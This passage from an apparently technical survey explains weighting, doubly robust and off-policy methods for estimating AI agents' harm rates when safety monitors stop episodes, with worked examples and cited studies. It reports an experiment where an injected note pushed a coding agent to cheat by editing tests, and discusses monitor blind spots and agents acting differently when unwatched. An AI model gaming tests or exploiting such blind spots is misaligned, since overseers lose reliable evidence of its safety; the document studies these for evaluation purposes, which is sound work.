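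Let *H*ₛ be the history recorded up to the decision at step *s*, and let *p*ₛ be the probability of a stop at that step, given *H*ₛ and that the episode is still running. An episode that is still unstopped after step *t* gets the weight

*W*ₜ = 1 / [(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₜ)]

This works because the episodes that continue past step 1 are a fair sample of all episodes with the same history at that step, provided that stops depend only on that history and chance. A share 1 − *p*₁ of the group continues, so weighting each continuing episode by 1/(1 − *p*₁) restores the group's original size. The same argument applies at each later step to episodes that share a longer history. For example, an episode that faced a 50 per cent chance of a stop at one step and a 20 per cent chance at another had a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of continuing past both, so its weight is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

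If *Y* is an outcome that is settled by step *t*, and *R*ₜ equals 1 if no stop came before then and 0 otherwise, the result is

E[*R*ₜ × *W*ₜ × *Y*] = E[*Y*]

The right-hand side is the average outcome without stops. The analyst weights a harm at step 40 using only the weight built up before step 40, since no later stop could have hidden it. To get a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve, the analyst replaces the counts *d*ₛ and *n*ₛ with sums of weights. If all episodes have the same chance of being stopped at each step, the weighted and ordinary curves are the same.

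Weighting needs the two conditions that Wen and colleagues set out for recovering the result without stops. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2026) states them for each step. *Sequential independence* means that, given the latest history, stops are unrelated to when the event would happen. *Positivity* means that every history that can occur has some chance of continuing.

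A hidden cause of both stops and harm breaks sequential independence. Martinussen, Knudsen and Rytgaard (2026), in *Debiased inference for stochastic treatment interventions with survival outcomes*, give a medical example that applies readily to agents. Suppose an unrecorded trait with an average value of 1 multiplies both an episode's hazard of harm and its hazard of a stop. Let *M* and *N* be the total hazards of harm and of a stop, respectively, that an episode with a value of 1 has accumulated so far. With the trait distributed as in their example, the average hazard of harm without stops is proportional to 1/(1 + *M*), but the hazard estimated from the record is proportional to 1/(1 + *M* + *N*). If *M* and *N* stay equal as they rise to 1, half of all episodes would end in harm without stops, but an analyst who can't see the trait would estimate 42 per cent.

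### Weighting the worked example

The monitor stops 90 per cent of episodes with a warning sign, chosen at random, so each one that continues gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The monitor never stops episodes without a warning sign, so they keep a weight of 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Warned episodes that continue, after weighting | 20 × 10 = 200 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Unwarned episodes | 800 | 950 |
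| Harms, after weighting | 10 × 10 + 40 = 140 | 2.5 × 10 + 76 = 101 |
| Estimated harm rate | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| Effective sample size | 357 | 690 |

The weights recover the true rates without stops and the correct ranking. The price is precision. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry roughly the same information:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

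For A, the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,800, or 357. Even that is too high here, because the heavy weights fall on the warned episodes, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict. With 1,000 complete episodes per agent, the 95 per cent margin on the 3.9-point gap would be about 2.8 points. Calculated from the effective sample sizes, the margin would be 4.2 points, but the actual margin with weights is about 6.4. The tester would need roughly 2,700 episodes per agent to bring that margin below the gap. B's estimate depends on about five warned episodes, and one more harm among them would raise it by one percentage point.

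### Estimating, stabilising and trimming weights

When the stopping probabilities are unknown, the analyst has to estimate them. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* uses a logistic regression with one row per patient and visit, like the discrete-time hazard model but with censoring as the event. An agent's log would need one row per step, with the warning score and recent actions among the variables. Leaving out the warning sign would give the Kaplan–Meier estimate again.

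*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* fits a separate model for each arm of a trial, which doubles the number of parameters and may reduce precision. Separate models are a sensible precaution for agents if human operators stop the episodes, since operators may react differently to the same behaviour in an agent they already distrust.

*Stabilised* weights replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of remaining unstopped given less information, such as only the step number. For A, that probability is 0.82, so a warned episode that continues gets a weight of 8.2 and an unwarned one gets 0.82. The harm rate is still 14.0 per cent and the effective sample size still 357, because every weight is multiplied by the same 0.82, which cancels out. Stabilising helps more when stops occur at many steps, because ordinary weights grow as an episode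 goes on and late steps would dominate a hazard model fitted to all steps at once. If the numerator also uses the type of task, the comparison has to adjust for the type of task.

*Trimming* caps the weights. With a cap of 5, the effective sample sizes rise to 623 and 884, but the harm rates become 10.0 per cent for A and 9.1 per cent for B. The gap shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.9, exactly as it would if the monitor had stopped half of the warned episodes and the analyst had dropped them. A cap below about 3.7 would reverse the ranking. The episodes with extreme weights are often the dangerous ones, so the analyst should report results at several caps.

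### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting uses the history only to predict stops. An analyst can also use it to predict harm. Let *m* be the predicted probability of harm for an episode, given its history at the halfway point, let *R* equal 1 if the episode continued and 0 otherwise, and let *W* be its weight. A *doubly robust* estimate of the harm rate is the average over all episodes, including the stopped ones, of

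*m* + *R* × *W* × (*Y* − *m*)

The first term fills in a prediction for every episode. The second corrects the errors in those predictions, using the episodes that continued. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right.

| Analyst's assumptions about A's warned episodes | Sum of predictions | Correction | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts harm in 30%, weight 10 (correct weight) | 100 | 10 × (10 − 6) = 40 | 14.0% |
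| Predicts harm in 50% (correct prediction), weight 5 | 140 | 5 × (10 − 10) = 0 | 14.0% |
| Predicts harm in 30%, weight 5 | 100 | 5 × (10 − 6) = 20 | 12.0% |

When both parts are correct, the margin on the gap between the agents also falls, from 6.4 points to about 5.5.

The benefit can be much greater when many steps each contribute a factor to the weight. In simulations, Garriga and colleagues estimated how much each patient's chance of survival would differ between two treatment sequences. Weights alone gave a root-mean-square error of 0.081 for survival over two time steps and 0.237 over eight, while the doubly robust version had errors of 0.030 and 0.043. The weights also corrected for which treatment each patient received, so these figures overstate the error that censoring alone would cause. Predictions alone did nearly as well as the doubly robust version over eight steps, with an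 error of 0.047. For agents that take hundreds of steps, a good model of what follows each kind of prefix may therefore matter more than precise weights.

### When the tester knows the stopping rule

Analysts of medical trials have to guess why patients left, but a tester who built the monitor can log its score at every step, its threshold and any random draw it used, and then read each *p*ₛ from the log.

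In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), the testers design the censoring themselves. They want to know how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. They can't sample every prompt until an unsafe response appears, so they include each prompt *i* with probability πᵢ and draw at most *f*ᵢ responses to it. Each included prompt then has a known weight of 1/πᵢ.

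Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimize the average weight within a total budget of *B* responses. For prompts with πᵢ below 1, πᵢ is proportional to 1/√*f*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is the prompt's cap, so a prompt with a cap four times as high gets half the probability. If there are *n* prompts and no cap exceeds *M*, no weight exceeds the larger of 1 and *nM*/*B*. With 1,000 prompts, a budget of 10,000 responses and caps of at most 50, the largest possible weight is 5.

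They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with about 99,000 prompts, seeking lower bounds on the time to an unsafe response that hold for 90 per cent of prompts. The bounds from their design held for close to 90 per cent at every budget. A simpler design that drew the caps independently of the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The guarantee requires that the testers never change a cap in response to the model's output, so it rules out a monitor that reacts to the agent. Sequential weights allow such a monitor if the log contains everything it reacts to.

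### When the monitor stops every warned episode

Most monitors use a fixed threshold, for instance halting every episode whose score reaches 0.8. The tester then knows the stopping rule exactly, but positivity fails because an episode that reaches the threshold has zero probability of continuing. The weight would be 1/0, and there are no continuing episodes to apply it to.

Suppose the monitor in the example stopped all warned episodes. Every remaining episode would have a weight of 1, and the weighted harm rates would be 5.0 per cent for A and 8.0 per cent for B. The usual diagnostics would look good, with no large weights and effective sample sizes of 800 and 950. Summing the weights would reveal the problem, because they should add up to about the number of episodes that started. A's would add up to 800 instead of 1,000 because the 200 warned episodes are missing.

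A fitted model can hide this failure. A logistic regression on the monitor's score produces a smooth curve, which may give an episode scoring 0.79 a large weight, as if it could represent episodes that scored 0.95. A doubly robust estimate has the same weakness, because the data used to fit its model of harm also include no warned episodes that continued. Without further data, A's rate without stops could be anywhere between the worst-case bounds of 4.0 and 24.0 per cent.

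Some monitors behave partly at random even when their thresholds are fixed. A language model may score the same prefix 0.78 on one run and 0.83 on the next. The tester can run the monitor on a stored prefix many times to estimate how often it would have halted the episode. The weights must then condition on the prefix and not on the observed score, because the score determines whether the episode stops. This helps only near the threshold. Weighting cannot correct for the halted episodes whose prefixes always score 0.95 unless the operator deliberately lets a random few of them continue.

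### Logs with several kinds of stop

A single log can contain budget stops, crashes and a monitor's halts, each with its own causes. *Dynamic risk assessment by landmark modeling* addresses a similar problem in medicine, where some patients leave for unrelated reasons and others leave the group under study because they receive a treatment. It uses separate weights for the two kinds of censoring.

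In their WebShop study, Raghu and colleagues treated budget stops and parser failures differently. They wanted to evaluate an agent's own confidence. At each step *t*, the agent reports a probability *F*ₜ that it will eventually succeed, and their *Trajectory Proper Score* adds up a rating of each report:

TPS = *w*₁ × *s*(*F*₁, *Y*) + *w*₂ × *s*(*F*₂, *Y*) + … + *w*_T × *s*(*F*_T, *Y*)

*Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the evaluator chooses the weights *w*ₜ, which have nothing to do with censoring. The rating *s* is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that only the true probability earns the best expected score. When a step budget ends the run, *Y* is unknown, so the score of the recorded prefix uses an average instead:

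*q* × *s*(*F*ₜ, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *s*(*F*ₜ, 0)

where *q* is the probability that a run with this prefix would have succeeded if it had continued. For the 145 WebShop runs that reached the cap, Raghu and colleagues set *q* to 0, which scores them as failures. That is exact for success within the budget but pessimistic for eventual success.

Including these runs raised the average score for the agent's recalibrated stated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657. The score rose because this confidence was low, and a low forecast is penalized little when the outcome counts as a failure, not because the agent performed better. For the one confidence signal that averaged above 0.5, including the same runs lowered the score by 2.07.

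The method assumes that, for a given task, the time of the stop is unrelated to the time at which the outcome would have been settled. It also assumes that, given the prefix, the stop carries no further information about success. Raghu and colleagues say that monitor-driven stops and parser failures violate these assumptions and call for IPCW or doubly robust methods. A monitor that reads only the logged prefix does violate the timing assumption, but it can satisfy the second assumption, which is the kind of condition IPCW needs. To correct for the 192 runs that ended in parser failures, an analyst would have to predict garbled output from the prefix, and some of the runs likely to produce it would need to have stayed readable.

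## Off-policy evaluation and randomised stops

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. It is useful when trying out the new policy would be expensive, risky or unethical (Jiang and Li, 2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). A monitored agent's log is data of this kind, because the agent and the monitor produced it together, and a tester may want to know what the agent would do alone or under a different monitor.

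### Importance sampling over trajectories

Suppose an agent begins 80 per cent of its episodes with a web search and 20 per cent with a database query. Harm occurs in 1 per cent of the episodes that begin with a search and 10 per cent of those that begin with a query, so the overall harm rate is 2.8 per cent. A new version of the agent makes each choice half the time and otherwise behaves the same. To estimate its harm rate from the old log, the analyst gives each search episode a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each query episode a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted harm rate is 5.5 per cent, which is correct for the new version.

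This method is called *importance sampling*. Over a whole trajectory, the analyst computes one ratio per step:

ρₜ = π₁(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ) / π₀(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ)

Here π₀ is the policy that produced the data (the *behaviour policy*), π₁ is the policy under evaluation (the *target policy*), *a*ₜ is the action and *H*ₜ the history. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, each trajectory of *K* steps contributes

(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_K) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_K)

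and the estimate is the average over trajectories. To estimate a harm rate, the analyst sets the reward to 1 at the step of the first harm and 0 elsewhere. The environment's own randomness, such as what a search returns, cancels out of the ratios because it is the same under both policies.

The estimate is right on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the target policy chooses them with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent. Then 10,000 episodes carry about as much information as 1,070 equally weighted ones if each episode has 10 steps, and less than one if each has 50.

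### The per-decision and doubly robust forms

An action at step 40 can't change a reward at step 10. The *per-decision* form therefore weights each reward using only the ratios up to that point:

ρ₁*r*₁ + ρ₁ρ₂*r*₂ + ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃*r*₃ + …

Another variant divides each weight by the average weight at the same step. This lowers variance but introduces a bias that disappears as the amount of data grows. Jiang and Li call the combination of both changes the most practical of these estimators, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that even this version is often too noisy to be useful.

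The doubly robust estimate also extends to sequences of actions. Let *q̂*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ) be the predicted total reward from step *t* onwards if the agent takes action *a*ₜ and then follows the target policy, and let *v̂*(*H*ₜ) be the average of these predictions over the actions the target policy might take. Starting from the last step and working backwards, the analyst computes

*V*ₜ = *v̂*(*H*ₜ) + ρₜ × [*r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁ − *q̂*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

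with *V* equal to zero after the final step. The bracket is the prediction error. If the predictions are good, the weights multiply small errors instead of whole rewards. Setting all predictions to zero gives back the per-decision form.

As in the one-step version, correct weights keep the estimate right on average, as long as the predictions come from separate data. Jiang and Li therefore value the predictions only for reducing variance. Even perfect predictions remove only the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, so the variance can remain large if the environment is very unpredictable.

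### The monitor as part of the behaviour policy

To apply this to stops, the analyst treats "agent plus monitor" as the behaviour policy and "agent alone" as the target. At each step, the monitor stops the episode with probability *p*ₜ, and otherwise the agent chooses its action. For a step that continues, the ratio is

[1 × π(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ)] / [(1 − *p*ₜ) × π(*a*ₜ | *H*ₜ)] = 1/(1 − *p*ₜ)

The ratio for a stop is 0, because the agent alone would never be stopped. The product of these ratios over an episode's steps is its IPCW weight. The agent's own action probabilities cancel, which helps because the providers of many commercial models don't disclose them.

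The target can also be the same agent behind a different monitor. Suppose the operator in the worked example wants to know what would happen if the monitor stopped 50 per cent of warned episodes instead of 90. Each warned episode that continued gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated harm rate is (10 × 5 + 40)/1,000, or 9.0 per cent, for A and 8.85 per cent for B. The operator can therefore estimate from the existing log that B would be slightly safer than A under the more lenient monitor. These weights are half as large as those for removing the monitor, so the estimate is more precise.

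Evaluating a different agent from the same log is much harder, because the action probabilities no longer cancel. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the probability ratios by training a model of the environment and simulating the new agent inside it. This removes the problem of large weights, but the estimate then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

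### What long runs cost

Even when the agent's actions cancel, the chances of continuing multiply. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of stopping an episode before each action, few episodes get far:

| Step | Episodes that reach it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 169 |

Out of 1,000 episodes, about 77 reach step 50, and each stands for 13.

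The per-decision form helps because it gives early harms a small weight. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent hazard of harm per step, and harm doesn't end the episode. Without stops, 39.5 per cent of episodes would contain a harm by step 50. With 1,000 episodes, the 95 per cent margin of error is 13.8 percentage points if the analyst uses only the episodes that reach step 50, and 7.7 points with per-decision weights. It would be 3.0 points with no stops.

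Real monitors rarely spread their stops this evenly. If a monitor never stops an episode at an unflagged step, those steps leave the episode's weight unchanged, so the weight depends on how many flags the episode collects. If the monitor makes a new random draw at each flag, with a one-in-ten chance of letting the episode continue, an episode that survives two flags has a weight of 100, and one that survives three has a weight of 1,000. If it draws only once, at the first flag, and lets the chosen episodes run to their end, their weight stays at 10.

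Analysts can also weight situations instead of trajectories, which avoids multiplying ratios. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses this method, called *marginal importance sampling*. Each situation's weight is how often the target policy visits it divided by how often it appears in the data. For agent A, warned episodes make up 20 per cent of second halves without a monitor and 2.4 per cent of those in the log, so each gets a weight of 8.2, regardless of how many steps came before. The method needs situations that recur, and the full prefixes of a language model agent hardly ever do, so the analyst has to group them by features such as the warning sign.

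### When the log explains the stops

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, study what dropout does to off-policy evaluation. In their model, a subject who drops out never returns, as with a stopped episode. The probability of dropping out right after an action is

λ(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *R*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁)

where *S*ₜ is the current state, *A*ₜ the action, and *R*ₜ₊₁ and *S*ₜ₊₁ the reward and state that follow. The dropout is *ignorable* if, given the recorded history, it is unrelated to the next reward and state. It is *nonignorable* if it depends on them, because those are exactly the values that go missing.

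Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary estimator remains valid without weights when dropout is ignorable. The estimator uses every recorded step, including those of subjects who later dropped out, to estimate the next reward and state from the current state and action. Under ignorable dropout, the subjects who stay are representative of all subjects with the same state and action, so the estimates for each step are correct, and chaining them together gives the correct total reward.

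Agent A shows how this works. All 1,000 first halves are in the log, and 20 per cent of them show a warning sign. Of the warned episodes that continued, 50 per cent ended in harm, compared with 5 per cent of unwarned ones. Chaining these rates gives

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14.0 per cent

which is the correct rate without stops. Dropping the stopped episodes gave 6.1 per cent because it also threw away their first halves, and with them the fact that a fifth of episodes show the sign. Like weighting, chaining works only if the analyst includes the warning sign and some warned episodes continue.

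### When the log doesn't explain them

If a monitor reads each proposed action and halts the episode before the software logs it, the stop depends on an action that is missing from the record, so the dropout is nonignorable. The recorded steps contain too few dangerous actions, and the ordinary estimator is biased. Wang and colleagues correct this by weighting each recorded step by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability of dropout at that step. For recorded steps, the analyst can see everything that λ depends on, but still has to work out how λ depends on it. Without further information this can be impossible, even if the analyst knows the mathematical form of both the dropout and the rewards.

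The extra information can come from a *shadow variable*, which has to meet two conditions:

- It is related to the next reward and state.
- Once the current state, the action and the next reward and state are given, it has no further connection with whether the record breaks off.

For an agent, a candidate is the score that another monitor silently gave the prefix, provided the monitor that stops episodes never sees that score. Suppose 2,000 episodes reach a certain step, half with a high silent score and half with a low one.

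| Silent score | Episodes | Recorded, next action dangerous | Recorded, next action harmless | Halted, next action unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 80 | 570 | 350 |
| Low | 1,000 | 20 | 855 | 125 |

Let *u* be the weight for a recorded dangerous action and *v* the weight for a harmless one. In each row, the weighted episodes must add up to 1,000:

80*u* + 570*v* = 1,000

20*u* + 855*v* = 1,000

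The solution is *u* = 5 and *v* ≈ 1.05, so the monitor halts 80 per cent of dangerous actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The 100 recorded dangerous actions therefore represent 500, or 25 per cent of the 2,000 episodes. Dangerous actions make up only 6.6 per cent of the recorded actions.

The example also shows why both conditions matter. If the silent score were unrelated to danger, the two rows would look alike and give only one equation for two unknowns. If the acting monitor also reacted to the silent score, each row would need its own pair of weights, leaving four unknowns and two equations. Wang and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis if the choice of shadow variable is doubtful. A tester who controls the software can instead log the proposed action before the monitor can halt the episode, which is easier.

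Wang and colleagues tested their estimator in simulations in which subjects with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. Each simulation had 1,000 subjects and ten steps, and they repeated it 250 times. Under ignorable dropout, the ordinary estimator had a bias of −0.03, and 94.4 per cent of its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value. Under nonignorable dropout, the bias was −0.61, about the size of one standard error, and only 82.0 per cent of the intervals contained the true value. With 500 subjects, 90.4 per cent had contained it. Coverage fell with more data because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. The weighted estimators had biases of at most 0.02 in either direction and coverage of 93 to 94 per cent.

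They also used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, to evaluate treatment policies for sepsis. About 72 per cent of the patients had incomplete records for the 48-hour window, mostly because they left intensive care early. Those patients were probably healthier, so the ordinary estimator should be too low. Weighting did raise the estimates, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, with standard errors of 0.33 to 0.61. Since the true values are unknown, we can't tell from this result which estimator is better.

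For a clearer test, Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete records and cut some short using their own dropout rule. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. The table gives the estimated values of four policies, the last three from different learning algorithms.

| Policy | Complete records | Cut records, ordinary | Cut records, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
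| Clinicians' usual practice | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| BCQ | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Weighting removed most of the bias. The ranking was correct even without weighting, because all four estimates came from the same cut records and were too low by similar amounts. If a monitor stops two agents at different rates, the bias could differ between them and make the unweighted ranking wrong. The confidence intervals were also far wider than the differences among the three learned policies.

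### Censored survival times and missing rewards

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) covers a single decision followed by a wait, such as sending a customer an offer and measuring the time until a purchase. Standard off-policy estimators treat the end of the record as the event. Applied to agent A, they would count every stop as a harm and give the composite rate of 23.0 per cent.

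Kubota and colleagues multiply the usual importance ratio by a censoring weight. A second version also uses predictions of survival. They tested both on data built from a Starbucks reward programme, with artificial censoring that depended on customers' characteristics. The mean squared error was 216.7 for ordinary importance sampling, 11.8 with censoring weights, and 10.7 with survival predictions added. The version with predictions tolerates an error in either the action probabilities or the survival model, but the censoring model must be correct.

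The method assumes that, given the action and what is known at the start, censoring is unrelated to survival. This assumption suits a budget that varies with the type of task, but not a monitor that reacts to a warning sign halfway through. For agent A, the method would give the same 6.1 per cent as the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Q-Learning with Censored Data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) had already used censoring weights to learn a sequence of treatments when patients go through different numbers of stages. Its assumption is stricter, because censoring must be independent of both the patient's condition and the time of failure.

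*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) addresses rewards that go missing while the episode continues, for instance when patients who feel worse skip a questionnaire but still have blood tests. Its shadow variable is the next state, which is already logged. The paper uses this variable to build a *bridge function*, a score for each next state that equals the true reward on average.

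Suppose an agent's step is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and the next tool call works after 90 per cent of good steps and 30 per cent of bad ones. If the analyst scores a working call 1.17 and a failed one −0.5, the score averages 1 after good steps and 0 after bad ones. If the next call works after 60 per cent of the unrated steps, their average reward is 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.5. The analyst learns the scores from rated steps and does not need to model why ratings are missing.

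Wei and colleagues deleted between 20 and 80 per cent of the rewards from the records of 13,943 MIMIC-III patients. Their method, which uses bridge functions, had the smallest bias at every level. It beat an adaptation of Wang and colleagues' weights, among other methods, but those weights were designed for subjects who drop out, so the result doesn't show that bridge functions are better for stopped episodes. Bridge functions can't be used on stopped episodes, because a stopped episode has no next state. They could help a tester whose human graders skip some steps of an agent that keeps running.

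### Interventions decided by a coin

All these corrections are simpler if the tester sets the probabilities. Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford randomised interventions within each episode. Whenever the agent reached an eligible point, such as a proposed tool call, the software recorded the history and the proposal, then intervened with probability one half. The agent continued either way, and the software drew again at the next eligible point. Hidden factors in the agent or the environment could not influence the draw.

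The study estimates three quantities. Two of them are *blips*, the change in the expected final outcome from intervening at one point:

1. The blip with randomised continuation compares intervening now with not intervening, while a coin still decides all later interventions.
2. The blip with no-treatment continuation makes the same comparison with no later interventions.
3. The policy gain, defined earlier, is the effect of following a whole rule, such as "review every order cancellation".

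The policy gain isn't the sum of the blips, because an intervention changes what the agent does next and therefore which later interventions are possible.

The blip with randomised continuation is the easiest to estimate. The later coin tosses already match the estimand, so only the current toss needs a weight, and that weight is 2 however long the episode is. The study adds predictions of the outcome to reduce the variance, as in a doubly robust estimate.

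The other two quantities are harder to estimate. If an agent makes ten tool calls, the chance that the coin never selects one for review is 1 in 1,024, so weighting would rely on about two of 2,280 such episodes. Sawarni and colleagues instead use a *structural nested mean model*, which describes the effect of each intervention in terms of a few features, such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. The analyst subtracts the modelled effects of later interventions from each outcome. Because a coin flip determined the current intervention, subtracting its effect too should leave a remainder unrelated to the flip, and the analyst chooses the effects that make this true. This method assumes that the model's features describe the effects correctly.

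### What the Stanford study found

In τ-bench Retail, an agent handles orders and accounts for simulated customers. GPT-6 Luna reviewed the tool calls of two agents, one built on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent ran 228 tasks ten times. Reviews made GPT-5 nano more successful, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the overall effect of reviewing calls that read data was close to zero, but the effect was positive for calls that looked up account details.

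The study also checked its estimates of policy gain by testing nine rules for GPT-5 nano in 456 new episodes each. Each rule reviewed one family of calls. The original estimates for all nine rules came from the same 2,280 randomised episodes. Both methods found a positive gain for every rule, and for eight of the nine, the direct estimate from new episodes fell within the original estimate's confidence interval. This is good evidence that randomised episodes can replace many separate experiments, although it comes from one agent on one benchmark.

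ToolSandbox is a simulated phone with 33 tools for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The experiment used 3,096 episodes per agent. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the category "time and calculations" raised the benchmark score by 1.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues report on 49 groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so about two intervals per set of estimates would miss the true value by chance. The timestamp result is therefore a lead to test again, which is how they present such estimates.

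The intervention in ImpossibleBench was an attack, a note encouraging the agent to break the rules by editing the tests. The agent, built on Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at each coding problem, and half of the problems had tests that contradicted each other. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent got this note or a neutral one. The table gives the effect of the attack on the share of episodes that ended in a violation.

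| When the agent got the note | Increase in violations (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The effect after each failure comes from a fair comparison, because the coin randomly splits the episodes that reach that point. The difference between the effects after the first and fifth failures is harder to interpret. An episode reaches a fifth failure only if the agent hasn't solved the problem, reported the tests or already cheated, so the two rows describe different sets of episodes, as in a landmark analysis. The intervals also overlap.

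The study left out 18 of its 1,236 ImpossibleBench episodes because their outcomes were missing. Leaving them out could change the overall violation rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points, though it could change the rate in a small group by more. All three experiments used fairly small models, and Sawarni and colleagues don't know whether the effects would be smaller or larger for stronger agents.

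### Randomising the stop itself

The Stanford study randomised reviews and feedback, not stops, so it provides no evidence about how often a halted agent would have gone on to do harm. The same design would work for stops, and the analysis would be simpler because the effect of a stop is the harm that would have followed. The tester only has to let a random share of flagged episodes continue and count how many end in harm.

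If the monitor stops every flagged episode, Li and colleagues would call what follows an *audit blind spot*: a situation that the target policy often visits and the log rarely or never contains. They fill such gaps with a limited number of new test runs, or *probes*, which they choose to minimise

Ψ = sum over all situations and actions of *d*²/*q*

where *d* is how often the target policy visits the situation and takes the action, and *q* is how often the log and probes together contain it. Ψ is 1 if the data match the target policy exactly and grows without limit as *q* approaches zero somewhere the target policy goes. Their algorithm runs the probes in rounds and updates its picture of the environment after each. It gave more accurate estimates than logs alone or other probe designs in two simulated environments and in a driving test based on Waymo's logs.

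Unless the tester can restore a saved state, a probe has to reach the blind spot from the start of an episode. If each agent runs as usual but without stops, getting 20 flagged continuations takes about 100 new episodes of A and 400 of B. Ψ also has no term for the damage a probe might do.

That damage can be weighed against the precision of the estimate. The table shows the results for 1,000 episodes of agent A if the monitor lets different shares of warned episodes continue. It assumes a doubly robust estimate with correct predictions.

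| Warned episodes that continue | Harms in those episodes | 95% margin on A's harm rate without stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 50 | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 20 | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 10 | 4.7 points |
| 5% | 5 | 6.4 points |

Cutting the share from 100 to 20 per cent prevents 80 harms and widens the margin by only 1.4 points. Below 10 per cent, preventing each further harm widens the margin much more.

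Whether even five harms are acceptable depends on what they are. In a sandbox with invented customers and no internet connection, a leaked database hurts nobody, so the tester can let many flagged episodes continue. In live use, the operator can sometimes block the harmful action at the last moment and record the attempt as the event. This reveals the outcome without the damage, but it fails if the harm builds up through actions that each look innocent. If a flag points to irreversible damage, the operator has to stop every episode with that flag. For those flags, the tester can only put worst-case bounds on the harm rate without stops, and should report a separate estimate for the flags where some episodes continued.

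Software should make the random draw after the flag, log the probability and hide the result from the agent, which might behave differently if it knew that nobody would stop it. People should still be able to halt episodes that the draw allowed to continue. Each of these halts is an informative stop with an unknown probability, so the tester has to record it separately and censor the episode at that point.

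## Continuing stopped episodes by replay and simulation

Weighting and off-policy evaluation use similar episodes that continued to estimate how stopped episodes would have gone. A tester can often observe the missing continuation instead. The monitor can score an episode without stopping it, or the tester can restore a stopped episode from a saved state and let the agent continue. If neither is possible, a simulator can predict what would have followed. These methods work even when the monitor stops every episode that triggers a warning, a case weighting can't handle. They assume that the agent behaves in the observed or simulated continuation as it would have in the original episode.

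### Monitors that score without stopping

If the monitor in the worked example only recorded its scores, all 200 of A's warned episodes would continue, and simple counting would give the correct rate of 14.0 per cent. The tester can also try different thresholds on the same log, because a stop removes only the steps after it. This doesn't work for monitors like the critic in the Intervention Paradox study, which changed what the agent did next.

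*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates stops on 2,183 finished web-agent runs. Of these, 774 came from WebArena-Lite, whose websites are reproducible copies, and 1,409 from Online-Mind2Web, which uses 136 live websites. At each step, the monitor estimates the risk of failure from signs such as repeated actions and errors. Some versions also ask the agent for its next action ten times and measure how much the answers vary. The simulated rule cuts a run at the first step where the risk exceeds a threshold. Cutting a run that succeeded counts as a false cut.

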